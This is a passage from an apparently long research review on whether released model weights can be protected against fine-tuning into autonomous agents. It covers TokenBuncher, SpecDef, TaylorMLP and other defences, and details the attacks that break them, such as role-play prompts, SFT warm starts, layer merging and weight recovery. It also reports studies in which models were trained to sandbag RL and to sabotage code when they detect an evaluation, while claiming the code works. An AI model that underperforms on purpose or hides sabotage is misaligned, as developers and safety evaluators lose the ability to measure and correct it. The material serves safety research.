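Feng and colleagues attacked all three models with four RL algorithms (GRPO, PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++) and compared TokenBuncher with RepNoise and CTRAP. They report that TokenBuncher cut the harmful score by an average of 52.4 percentage points, RepNoise by 2.7 and CTRAP by 10.1. These averages include scores from before any attack, when even the unprotected models refused most requests. The "after RL" column below gives the averages without those scores. The last two columns are for Qwen2.5-7B before any attack.

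| Defence | Reported cut | Harmful score after RL | Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.9% | 89.4% | 56.8% |
| RepNoise | 2.7 | 61.7% | 77.0% | 50.2% |
| CTRAP | 10.1 | 53.3% | 60.2% | 27.6% |
| TokenBuncher | 52.4 | 0.6% | 87.6% | 56.1% |

CTRAP's eight post-attack scores for Ministral-8B are identical to its scores for Qwen2.5-3B, which looks like a copying error, so CTRAP's average may be slightly off. RepNoise and CTRAP are defences against SFT, so their failure mainly shows that such protection does not carry over to RL.

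TokenBuncher has little effect on normal use. The protected Qwen2.5-7B answered 96.0% of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, compared with 98.4% without protection and 59.6% with SEAM. Harmless fine-tuning also worked about as well as before, both with SFT on a number puzzle and with RL on grade-school arithmetic. Feng and colleagues then attacked the fine-tuned models with harmful RL, and the defence still worked.

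TokenBuncher did less well on a reasoning model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion parameters. The RL attack did not raise the protected model's rate of harmful answers, but that rate was already about 12% before the attack. Current agents mostly reason at length before they act, so this result matters more for agency than the results on chat models.

An experiment in the early version comes closer to teaching a new ability. Feng and colleagues used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B on harmful requests and most of the WMDP questions, then tested it on the rest. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions rose from 50.3% to 67.2% without protection, to 62.2% with low entropy alone, and to 55.7% with the full TokenBuncher. Chemistry scores followed a similar pattern, except that the full defence pushed accuracy below its starting point. The low-entropy training kept the model refusing openly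 harmful requests, but it did little to slow learning from questions that read like an ordinary exam, where most of the protection came from the noise. Agentic tasks sound at least as ordinary, so low-entropy training alone may do little to slow learning on them too.

### Adaptive attacks

Feng and colleagues also played an attacker who knows how TokenBuncher works. HarmBench in the table is a second set of 400 harmful requests.

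| Attack on a protected model | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| More random sampling | up to 1.8% | up to 3.1% |
| 8 or 16 attempts per request instead of 4 | up to 1.5% | up to 1.6% |
| 200 or 500 steps instead of 100 | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| New requests, plainly worded or in slang | up to 1.8% | up to 1.6% |
| Requests hidden in role-play and invented scenarios | 13.5% | 14.1% |
| Rewarding high entropy as well as harm | 0.2% | 1.6% |
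| Harmful requests mixed with 90% arithmetic | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Harmful behaviour tied to a secret trigger word | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Rewarding entropy attacks the defence where it should be weakest. Without the Token Noiser, this attack succeeded, with the harmful score on StrongREJECT reaching 71.9%. With it, the attack mostly produced nonsense. The test with larger groups was less demanding than it sounds, because Feng and colleagues reduced the number of requests per step to keep the total computation constant.

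Role-play scenarios bypassed the defence because they differed from the requests in the defender's data. Adding some of these scenarios to that data and training for another 100 steps brought the scores back to 0.5% and 0.0%. But a developer can do this only before release, and only for the scenarios it thinks of.

The most important attack for agency is SFT followed by RL, because developers normally make agents that way. Feng and colleagues ran up to 2,000 steps of harmful SFT on the protected model, saved copies along the way and gave each copy 100 steps of RL. This restored harmful behaviour. They argue that the defence still helps, because the protected model lost much of its mathematical ability by the time it was as harmful as an unprotected model after RL. It lost that ability sooner when they added SEAM's self-destructive training.

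That comparison overstates the defence's effect, because the unprotected model went through RL alone, without the SFT, and SFT on this kind of data is destructive by itself. At the same learning rate, it had cut an unprotected Qwen2.5-7B's arithmetic score from 89.4% to 33.2%. A fair control would put an unprotected model through SFT and RL in the same order, and an attacker with better examples might avoid much of the loss. The added SEAM training is not dependable protection either, since Kuo and colleagues got round SEAM. The early version of the paper used RepNoise instead of SEAM and reported harmful scores below 2% after SFT and RL, but Qi and colleagues had already broken RepNoise.

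Feng and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They call their work a first attempt and no "silver bullet", and say that attackers can still get harmful output, though the model loses some ability.

### What it would take to apply this to agents

As published, TokenBuncher would not stop anyone from training an agent with RL. Its benign reward is meant to preserve the model's behaviour on harmless tasks, and its test of harmless RL used arithmetic problems with checkable answers. Training on programming exercises checked by software tests is the same kind of RL, so an attacker could train an agent without using any requests that the defence treats as harmful.

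A developer could instead define multi-step tasks with tools as the restricted task and minimise entropy on all of them. But minimising entropy makes the model concentrate its probability on a particular output. For a harmful request that output is a refusal, and it doesn't matter if every refusal is the same. If the request is to fix a failing test, a model that is certain to refuse is useless as a coding tool, one that is certain of a wrong fix is worse, and one that is certain of the right fix is a better agent. RL itself tends to lower entropy as it improves a model. When Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on arithmetic, its accuracy rose while its entropy fell.

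One solution might be for the model to learn to hand the work back by writing a single command and asking the user to run it. A tool should behave this way, but a scaffold like mini-swe-agent would run the command itself, so the loop would still work. And if the scaffold presents each step as a new question from a programmer, the model may be unable to tell that it is in a multi-step task.

The Token Noiser looks more promising, because it targets ability and an agent needs ability at every step. In a separate test, a protected Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.8% in arithmetic after RL, against 89.0% without the noise. A loss of that size would hurt an agent badly over 50 actions. But the Token Noiser depends on normal use never encountering the noise. A coding tool usually has several reasonable names, functions and approaches to choose from, so it draws on many plausible tokens. Noise among those tokens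 would show up in its ordinary answers. A company that used RL to fit the tool to its own test suite would amplify the noise just as an attacker would.

TokenBuncher's threat model also assumes smaller compute budgets than agent training can involve. It excludes attackers with the resources for continued pretraining, which rules out anyone able to run midtraining on the scale of the Lightning experiment. The RL attacks of the usual length took less than two GPU-hours. Feng and colleagues argue that attackers will prefer such low-compute attacks to instruction-tuning a model from scratch, which they estimate takes 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours. Ai2 used 40 GPU-days, or 960 GPU-hours, on SERA, an ordinary research project, which is well within that range.

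SERA also learned from trajectories by SFT, so a defence against RL alone would not have affected it. Blocking RL could still matter for the strongest agents, whose developers use it after SFT, but only if the model also resists that initial SFT. Feng and colleagues did not test coding or tool-use tasks. Other researchers have locked models against RL on such tasks, which gives more direct evidence of how long the resistance lasts once an attacker begins with SFT.

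## Models trained to resist reinforcement learning on coding and tool-use tasks

A model that held back during RL could keep its developer from teaching it a useful skill, or from detecting a dangerous one in a safety test. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) studied this risk by training an open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, to fail at tasks it could do and then using RL to try to restore the skills. Two of the paper's four experiments involved coding and a third involved a search tool. These three are the closest published test of whether a developer could build a tool-only model that resists agentic RL.

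### Password-locked models

RL had largely defeated an earlier kind of locked model. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The training data were

$$D_{lock} = \{(x,\, y) : y \sim \pi^{weak}(x)\} \,\cup\, \{(pwd + x + pwd,\; y) : y \sim \pi^{strong}(x)\}$$

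where $x$ is a problem, $y$ is an answer, $\pi^{weak}$ is the weaker model and $\pi^{strong}$ is a version of the locked model that does its best. For coding, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to write programs as badly as the much smaller Pythia-1B.

Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the skill without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, SFT on a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. In expert iteration, one of their RL methods, the model attempts 640 problems, trains on the 64 best attempts and repeats the cycle 50 times. The method recovered most of the coding skill but worked less well on competition mathematics, because Pythia-1B is so weak there that a model imitating it rarely finds a correct solution. When the locked model wrote random tokens,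 RL had no successful attempts to reinforce.

A model that imitates a weak programmer still succeeds occasionally. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that these successes give RL a training signal that might be absent if a model hid its ability another way. The models in *Exploration Hacking* hide their ability by following a fixed strategy for failing, which they state in their reasoning before they answer.

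### Four locks against RL

All four experiments used GRPO, the algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task, to try to undo the lock. The first used KernelBench, a set of tasks that involve writing faster GPU code for parts of a neural network. Jang and colleagues also used RL to create the lock in this experiment. The model lost 1 point for a correct program, gained 0.5 for one that compiled but gave wrong results, and lost 0.1 for one that did not compile. They then tried to undo the lock by rewarding correct programs instead. The locked model stayed well below the ordinary model's performance for more than 500 steps, whereas a model that had only been instructed to fail recovered within 100.

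The second experiment compared two strategies on the multiple-choice biology questions of WMDP-Bio. One model learned to pick any wrong answer, and another learned to pick the shortest option. RL raised the first model's accuracy from 25%, the level of guessing, to over 50%. The second model's accuracy stayed flat, even though it followed its strategy only 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the first. These runs used four attempts per question. With eight, the shortest-answer model still usually resisted training, but in one run its resistance failed after about 500 steps.

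Jang and colleagues attribute the difference to the vanishing signal that TokenBuncher also relies on. A model following a fixed rule gives the same answer every time, so all its attempts get the same reward and RL has nothing to learn from. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always answers wrongly also gets the same reward every time, whichever wrong option it picks. The models' written reasoning suggests another cause. In one example, a wrong-answer model worked out that "the correct answer is likely B" and therefore chose C, so RL had to change only the last step. The shortest-answer model compared the lengths of the options and never worked out the biology, so an occasional lucky choice would do little to teach it to reason about the question.

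If this is right, it is a problem for a tool-only release. A coding tool has to work out the correct fix in order to give it to the programmer. A lock that only stopped the tool from acting on that fix would resemble the wrong-answer model, and RL would need to change the model only slightly.

For the third experiment, Jang and colleagues used BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 Python tasks with an average of 5.6 tests each. They wanted Qwen3-14B to fail only if the task contained a particular line of code, which imports software that the UK AI Security Institute uses for safety evaluations. A much larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, wrote the training examples. When a task contained the line, the larger model planned hidden bugs, wrote code that ran but failed the tests, and confidently argued that the code was correct. The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B by SFT on 50,000 examples, about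 half honest and half sabotaged.

The unlocked model passed about 65% of the tests. The locked model did as well when the line was absent but passed only about 20% when it was present. The lock withstood RL for longer when SFT had trained it in more thoroughly. After 40 steps of locking, RL raised the model's success on the triggered tasks to two or three times its starting level. After 180 steps of locking, the RL training curve stayed flat, and later tests showed only small gains, similar to those on ordinary tasks. The 180-step lock also held when the researchers changed the learning rate and batch size, the randomness of the model's attempts, or a regularisation setting.

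With this lock, the model's answers to the same task shared fewer phrases than the unlocked model's did, whereas TokenBuncher makes a model's attempts more alike. Varied programs still provide little training signal for RL if they all fail. Locking left the model's general knowledge intact but lowered its score on grade-school arithmetic. Jang and colleagues attribute this drop to the style of reasoning the model had copied.

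The fourth experiment was the closest to an agentic task. The model answered WMDP-Bio questions using a simulated web search, and it learned to search badly whenever a tag marked a question as part of an evaluation. For example, when asked about the ancestry of a virus, it searched for "biology studies" and "genetic information". RL then rewarded correct answers and, to a lesser extent, use of the tool. The locked model improved on untagged questions, but on tagged ones it searched more often and its accuracy fell. The reward for using the tool may have contributed, because useless searches earned it too.

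This last lock only partly suppressed the skill. The locked model still answered 80% of the tagged questions correctly, compared with 98% for an ordinary Qwen3-14B after the same RL. Such losses would compound over a long task, but the model remained quite capable on single questions.

The last two locks, in their present form, would not protect a released model, because anyone could leave out the tag or the import line. A developer would need a trigger that an agent builder cannot avoid, such as a record of earlier actions and their results. But ordinary debugging chats also contain that record, so the model would give those programmers deliberately broken code and argue persuasively that it works. Openly refusing to continue would be more honest and, if the refusal were a fixed response, might resist RL just as well.

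### Recovery by supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning quickly reversed both triggered locks. For the search task, Jang and colleagues collected 2,560 examples of the model using the tool properly and added the evaluation tag to half. Ten steps of training on these examples raised accuracy on tagged questions from 80% to 98%. On a separate, harder virology test, the model returned to its original level within 60 steps.

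For coding, the examples came from Qwen3-4B, a model less than a third the size of the locked one. Jang and colleagues kept the half of its solutions that passed the most tests, about 5,000 in all. The weakly locked model recovered in about 80 steps and the strongly locked one in about 100. Both ended up performing as well on triggered tasks as on ordinary ones. Removing the strong lock took fewer steps than installing it, which had taken 180 with the same training settings.

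The researchers call their assumptions optimistic. Qwen3-4B belongs to the same family as the locked model, so the locked model could easily imitate its reasoning, and a teacher that solved only 5% of the tasks would have supplied far fewer good examples. The training data also included tasks with the trigger, which someone unaware of the lock might not have. Such tasks would be easy to get if the trigger were the agent loop itself, because every agent trajectory contains that loop.

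### The warm-start argument

RL stalls on a locked model for lack of successes, and a warm start on the locked skill can supply them. An attacker therefore doesn't need an RL method that overcomes the lock. Let $C_{SFT}$ be the cost of that warm start and $C_{RL}$ the cost of the RL that follows. The whole attack then costs at most

$$C_{attack} \le C_{SFT} + C_{RL}$$

If RL works as well after the SFT warm start as it would on an unlocked model, the attacker would have needed $C_{RL}$ even without the lock. The lock adds at most $C_{SFT}$, so a model resists RL no longer than it resists SFT on the same skill.

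Jang and colleagues did not test SFT followed by RL, but Greenblatt and colleagues had done so with password-locked models. They first trained the models on a few answers from Pythia-7B, a weak model but better than the Pythia-1B they had been trained to imitate. This made the subsequent RL much more effective, especially when they stopped the SFT earlier than seemed best from the model's accuracy. The same sequence had restored harmful behaviour in models protected by TokenBuncher.

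RL can fail if the SFT warm start is too short. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) reports an experiment on ordinary, unlocked models that began RL after different amounts of SFT. With 21% of the full SFT run, the reward stayed at zero throughout RL in all three versions of the experiment. With 43%, it began to rise in two of them. A defence that slowed SFT could therefore also delay RL. If a defence only resists RL, the attacker can still do enough SFT to pass this threshold.

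Many agent builders would pass the threshold without knowing about the lock, because they use a warm start anyway. About half the papers in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of agents that search for and combine information, put SFT before RL. The developers of one such agent, WebSailor, found this step indispensable for complex web tasks. *InfoAgent* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for another search agent, on the grounds that base models commonly lack the planning and backtracking needed for such research.

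### Where a warm start might fail

The argument is weakest for tasks where no good examples exist to train on. Jang and colleagues point out in a summary of their results that, for long tasks at the frontier of AI, developers hope RL will discover the good traces. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on a weaker teacher's answers recovered less of a locked model's hidden ability. Answers from Llama-7B made their locked models better than Llama-7B itself, but often left them far below that hidden ability.

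A tool-only model could be in this position, since resistance matters most when the model is more capable than existing open agents. Public trajectories come from those agents and would not show the best the model could do. But a warm start only has to produce some successes, and RL can improve on them. The attacker could also begin with easier tasks that existing agents can do. The resistance would hold only if no available agent had succeeded at a task close enough to the target to provide a starting point.

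Attackers may also be able to start RL without any demonstrations. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a warm-up of 100 RL steps that gives credit for each test a program passes, followed by RL that rewards only complete solutions. The warm-up helps when the model solves a problem very rarely or never. Jang and colleagues likewise found that tasks with several tests were harder to lock than multiple-choice questions, because different attempts pass different tests. But partial credit isn't certain to work, because the strong lock on BigCodeBench held even though each task had several tests.

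In some cases a warm start makes the later RL worse. *POPE* (2026) reports that on hard reasoning problems, SFT narrowed the range of approaches the model tried, and the range stayed narrow through RL. The model solved fewer problems than one that skipped SFT and practised from the opening part of a known solution. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), imitating a stronger model's trajectories raised a small agent's reward on the training tasks, but its performance on new tasks fell back to that of a model without the warm start. This is probably because the agent had learned patterns specific to the training tasks, which RL then strengthened.

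Better training data can avoid some of these problems. *ASTER* (2026) compared different warm starts for a model that reasons with tools. Those based on a few short tool interactions did no better than RL alone, while one based on 45,000 selected examples gave the best results. After training on written critiques, the small agent in *Beyond Corrected Actions* matched the best result of RL alone on new tasks within about 60 of the 300 steps. Some warm starts only make training more reliable. In *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), SFT prevented occasional collapses into unusable tool calls but did not improve the final score.

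All of these comparisons involve models that RL could already train, and for those models a poor warm start can be worse than none. With a strongly locked model, RL alone would achieve almost nothing, so even a flawed warm start could help. The resulting agent might still be mediocre, and getting a good one might take several attempts with different data.

The evidence for the locks is also narrow. Jang and colleagues used one implementation of one RL algorithm on one family of models, and they say that other algorithms or longer training might recover more. Building locks that held without affecting other behaviour took careful design and many attempts. A developer would have to repeat that work to restrict agency, which is much broader than answering a set of quiz questions.

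The figures of 10 and 100 steps probably underestimate the SFT needed to turn a tool-only model into an agent, because the locked models still had the skills that the lock suppressed. In a toy experiment with very small networks, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. Even the models locked from the start had seen the correct behaviour alongside the password. A model that had never learned to act as an agent would need enough SFT to teach it the skill, but this would be because its training had left the skill out, and a lock against RL would add little to the amount needed.

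## SpecDef: releasing weights in a form that gradient training cannot use

SpecDef, which Rosati and colleagues published in February 2026, rewrites the released weights so that the model gives the same answers as before but breaks under ordinary gradient training. The defences described so far protect against training on particular data, such as virology papers or harmful requests, whereas SpecDef works whatever the data. This is attractive for a tool-only release, because the developer does not have to define where ordinary coding ends and agency begins.

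### Why curvature limits the learning rate

A gradient gives the slope of the model's error only at the current weights, and curvature is how fast that slope changes as the weights move. Take a single weight $w$ with error $\tfrac{a}{2}w^2$, a valley with its floor at zero and curvature $a$. The slope is $aw$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w_{new} = w - \eta a w = (1 - \eta a)\,w$$

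With $a = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, each step takes $w$ a tenth of the way to the floor. With $a = 100$ and the same rate, $w_{new} = -9w$, so each step overshoots the floor and lands nine times as far away on the other side. Training converges only if $\eta < 2/a$.

A model has billions of weights, and basic gradient descent uses one learning rate for all of them, so the steepest direction sets the limit. Suppose one direction has curvature 10,000 and another has curvature 1. The rate must stay below 0.0002, and at half that rate the shallow direction needs about 6,900 steps to get halfway to its floor. Cleverer methods also slow down. Nesterov's accelerated descent has the best guarantee of any method that uses only gradients, and to get within $\epsilon$ of the lowest error it needs

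$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0 - \theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

steps, where $L$ is the largest curvature and $\lVert\theta_0 - \theta_*\rVert$ is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. Raising $L$ by a factor of 10,000 makes this about 100 times as many steps.

The learning rate also has a practical minimum. Rosati and colleagues report that many language models learn nothing below about $10^{-6}$, because the updates are too small to have any numerical effect. If the curvature forces the rate below that minimum, the attacker has no usable rate. The researchers considered and rejected two other ways to slow training. A developer could try to place the model in a dead end that training cannot leave, but dead ends are rare in large networks and very hard to find. Moving the weights further from the attacker's goal does not work well either, since pretrained weights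 are already close to good solutions for most tasks.

### How SpecDef works

A weight matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others. Singular value decomposition writes the matrix as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ only rotate or reflect, and $\Sigma$ holds the stretch factors, called singular values, from largest to smallest. Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound on a model's largest curvature:

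$$L \ge q\,s_A\,s_B\,s_C$$

Here $s_B$ is the largest singular value of $B$, one of the model's weight matrices, and $s_A$ and $s_C$ are singular values of the two other matrices that multiply $B$ in the formula for the error's second derivatives. $q$, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well the main directions of the three matrices align. Unless the alignment is poor, a developer can raise the curvature as far as they like by enlarging the singular values of a single weight matrix.

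Enlarging them alone would ruin the model's answers, so SpecDef adds a second layer that cancels the change. It multiplies the largest singular values by a factor $\alpha$, which turns $\Sigma$ into $\tilde\Sigma$, and replaces $W$ with two layers:

$$W' = U\tilde\Sigma V^\top, \qquad D = U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top, \qquad D\,W' = W$$

For a small example, take a matrix that doubles the first number in its input and leaves the second alone, and let $\alpha$ be 10,000:

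$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 20{,}000 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} 0.0001 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

$W'$ maps the input $(1, 0)$ to $(20{,}000,\, 0)$, and $D$ maps that to $(2, 0)$, the same output $W$ gives. But if training raises the top-left entry of $D$ by 0.001, the output jumps from 2 to 22, whereas the same change to $W$ would move it only to 2.001. With half the squared error as the loss, the curvature for that entry of $D$ is $20{,}000^2$, or 400 million, so plain gradient descent diverges at any learning rate above $5 \times 10^{-9}$. At half that rate, the model would need more than 100 million steps to halve an error on the input $(0, 1)$, which does not pass through the enlarged entry.

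Most fine-tuning uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale the gradient so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step. The problem remains even then, because at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a single step on the top-left entry of $D$ changes the output by 0.2, or 10%.

SpecDef needs no training. Treating ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, took under 15 seconds. Treating every layer would roughly double a model's size, so Rosati and colleagues enlarged the top 25 singular values in only five randomly chosen layers in most of their language-model tests.

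### Divergence on Llama and GPT-OSS

Even with a multiplier of one billion, the treated Llama-3.1-8B scored within one point of the original model on four general benchmarks and on WMDP.

Rosati and colleagues then fine-tuned protected models three times at each learning rate. An attack succeeded if the model scored above 60% on WMDP-Bio or gave harmful answers more than 60% of the time. An attack failed by divergence if it doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

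| Attack | Steps needed without SpecDef | Smallest multiplier tested that made every run diverge |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning biology, Llama-3.1-8B | 26–120 | 2,500 |
| Harmful answers, Llama-3.1-8B | 40–293 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful answers, GPT-OSS-20B with LoRA | 193–580 | 10,000 |

The Llama attacks used five learning rates and the GPT-OSS attack used three. Most runs with multipliers above those in the table had collapsed by the first check, after ten steps.

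Too small a multiplier can help the attacker, because larger singular values produce larger gradients, which speed up training as long as it stays stable. With a multiplier of 10,000 and the lowest learning rate, at least one of the three runs on harmful answers survived, and it passed 60% within about 20 steps, compared with 293 for the unprotected model. Rosati and colleagues also used a multiplier of 10 to attack earlier defences. Models protected with RMU and RepNoise, which had withstood 510 steps of training, were broken in 23 and 26 steps.

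An attacker can also lower the learning rate. In a test of whether SpecDef could stop the image generator Stable Diffusion from relearning Van Gogh's style, a multiplier of 10,000 worked at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ but gave essentially no protection at $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-7}$. A multiplier of a million worked at all five rates tested.

Rosati and colleagues tried three second-order optimizers against SpecDef on the biology task, and all three failed at large enough multipliers. Every run diverged at a multiplier of 1,000 with Sophia, 10,000 with AdaHessian and 100,000 with Muon. At 1,000 and its highest learning rate, Muon reached the target in 140 steps, compared with 316 on the unprotected model. Second-order optimizers seem better suited to overcoming SpecDef because they estimate the curvature and take smaller steps where it is high, but their estimates are accurate only near the current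 weights. In the example, the enlarged entry of $W'$ and the tiny entry of $D$ multiply each other, so changing one changes the curvature for the other. Second-order methods that use little compute record each weight's own curvature and mostly ignore such interactions.

### Merging the layers and the limit theorem

An attacker can remove all of this protection by multiplying $D$ by $W'$. The product is the original $W$, apart from rounding error, and the model trains normally again. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this attack and did not try to disguise the added layers, which are easy to spot because ordinary models do not have two matrices in a row with nothing between them. An attacker should also be able to freeze the treated layers and train the rest of the model, because it still receives the same signals as before.

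They did not pursue a disguised version because they had proved that it would fail too. Suppose the largest singular value in any layer is $M$, and the attacker cannot tell how the developer compensated for it. The attacker can still split the layer in two, giving one part a largest singular value of $r$ and the other $M/r$. The larger of the two is smallest when $r = \sqrt{M}$. Splitting every one of $n$ layers into $k$ parts adds at most $(k-1)n$ layers and brings the largest singular value down to

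$$M^{1/k}$$

| Parts per layer ($k$) | Largest singular value, from 10,000 | Layers added per original layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 |

The model's size grows in proportion to $k$, while the developer's multiplier has to grow exponentially to keep up. A second theorem shows that, under standard assumptions, the input data and the activation functions (the simple non-linear steps between layers) can add only a limited amount of curvature. Any defence that raises curvature without limit must therefore do so through the weight matrices, which the attacker can then split.

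Rosati and colleagues measured the overhead of splitting on SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, after treating all its layers. Undoing a multiplier of 100,000 made the protected model about four times as large, and undoing 10 million made it about ten times as large. With the 10 million multiplier, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The same slowdown would raise SERA's $2,000 cost to at most $5,600, and the attacker could merge the extra layers back after training.

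SpecDef is therefore useful mainly in the safety regime, where nobody is attacking, because a routine fine-tuning run would fail at once instead of accidentally weakening a safeguard. RL also updates weights with gradients, so it should fail too, although the tests used only supervised training. But this failure would also stop a company from fitting a coding tool to its own repositories, so honest users would have good reason to merge the layers and share the result. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future versions might tie certain kinds of data to specific singular values, so that only training on those data fails. This would bring back the problem of separating agentic data from ordinary coding data.

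### Taylor-expanded weights

Other developers have tried to publish a model that people can run without ever seeing its real weights. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Taylor Unswift*, introduced a format called TaylorMLP, meant to let customers try a model privately before they apply for a licence. It replaces part of each layer with a Taylor series, which approximates a function near a point by a sum of powers. If a layer normally computes $W \cdot \mathrm{Act}(z + b)$ from a signal $z$, with activation function $\mathrm{Act}$ and offset $b$, the developer picks a typical signal $z_0$ and publishes only the coefficients

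$$\Theta_n = W \odot \frac{\mathrm{Act}^{(n)}(z_0 + b)}{n!}$$

where $\mathrm{Act}^{(n)}$ is the $n$-th derivative and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The user's computer adds up the terms $\Theta_n (z - z_0)^n$. Matching the original model's accuracy took four to eight powers and made it about four to nine times slower. The slowness is deliberate, to discourage large-scale unlicensed use.

The paper calls recovery of the original weights infeasible, but its attacks were weak because they discarded the published coefficients, which a real attacker would keep. They replaced the protected weights with random numbers and tried to relearn them from small datasets or from the original model's outputs. For Mistral-7B, accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 46% to 8%.

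Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, used them to recover the weights. Dividing one coefficient by another cancels the unknown weight:

$$\frac{\Theta_1}{\Theta_2} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Act}'(z_0 + b)}{\mathrm{Act}''(z_0 + b)}$$

The activation function is public, so the attacker can solve this for $z_0 + b$ and then work out $W$. Across six models of up to 13 billion parameters, the attack recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the protected weights to within 1%. Attacking the largest model took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor and cost $0.22.

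### Quantized-only releases

A developer could also publish only a compressed copy of a model. OpenAI released gpt-oss with more than 90% of its parameters in MXFP4, a format that uses 4.25 bits per parameter, so that the larger model fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU. A normal training update, like most unlearning updates, is usually too small to move a four-bit weight from one value to the next.

Users can easily get round that by converting the whole model to 16 bits and training it as usual, because a 16-bit number can represent every value a four-bit weight can take. The 20.9 billion parameters of the smaller model then take up about 42 gigabytes instead of 13. The conversion does not restore any precision that the compression removed, but OpenAI post-trained the model in the compressed format, so it works well without that precision. Users with less memory can leave the weights compressed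 and train a LoRA adapter instead. Rosati and colleagues undid the safeguards of GPT-OSS-20B in as few as 70 steps using LoRA on a single layer.

Even training directly in four bits is becoming practical. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) describes a method that trained the GPT-OSS-20B architecture to a standard quality target with only 5% more steps than 16-bit training. Compressing a model does little to stop people from training it into an autonomous agent.

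### Training without gradients

An attacker who cannot get useful gradients can use evolution strategies, which only require running the model and scoring it. Each round makes $N$ copies of the model, adds different random noise $\varepsilon_i$ to the weights of each, and scores the copies on a task. It then moves the original weights towards the noise that helped and away from the noise that hurt:

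$$\theta_{new} = \theta + \frac{\eta}{N}\left(Z_1\varepsilon_1 + Z_2\varepsilon_2 + \dots + Z_N\varepsilon_N\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $Z_i$ is copy $i$'s score relative to the others. Researchers long assumed that random noise could not search billions of weights efficiently. Earlier work used 10,000 or more copies even for networks with a few million weights.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, needed only 30. They trained models on Countdown, a puzzle whose solution is an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 8.1% to 61.2%, while the best RL result was 51.3%. The smallest Qwen model improved from 0.1% to 14.4%, while RL left it at 0.5% or below. Later results are more mixed. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports about the same accuracy as GRPO, the RL algorithm used in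 most of the attacks described earlier. But *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that the method makes models lose earlier abilities, which would hurt an agent.

Evolution strategies take about as much compute as RL. They need more attempts, but each attempt takes less compute because it doesn't require backpropagation. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts 32 noisy copies as using the same compute as GRPO with eight attempts per task. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), evolution strategies used 90,000 attempts on a 3-billion-parameter model and GRPO used 19,200, but GRPO took 1.2 to 1.3 times as many arithmetic operations. If an 8-billion-parameter model made 90,000 attempts, each a 32,000-token agent run, the total would be about $5 \times 10^{19}$ operations. That is close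 to what TAR's simulated attacks took, although generating text uses GPUs less efficiently.

Evolution strategies would not automatically defeat SpecDef. In the two-by-two example, noise of 0.001 on the top-left entry of $D$ shifts the output by 20, so most noisy copies would be broken. The attacker would have to avoid adding noise to the treated layers, and someone who knows which layers those are can merge them instead. Evolution strategies look more dangerous to defences like TokenBuncher, which deprive RL of the variation it needs by making every attempt at a request nearly identical. Qiu and colleagues always took each copy's most likely next token, so all the variation came from the noise in the weights. A model that gives one fixed refusal might still give different answers once its weights change, though a very confident refusal could remain unchanged under small amounts of noise.

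### Distilling the outputs into another model

Distillation trains another model to imitate the released one's outputs, so it does not change the protected weights. Someone who holds the weights can record the probability of every possible next token as well as the text, which teaches the new model more than the text alone. SpecDef is not meant to withstand distillation, and Yang and colleagues note that distillation would also work against weight formats like TaylorMLP.

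Copying all of a model's knowledge into a fresh network takes a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues used 60–80% of the compute of retraining to distil unlearned models into heavily randomised copies. An attacker who wants an agent can use less by distilling the protected model into an existing open agent. That agent can already use tools and recover from errors, so it only has to learn whatever the protected model does better.

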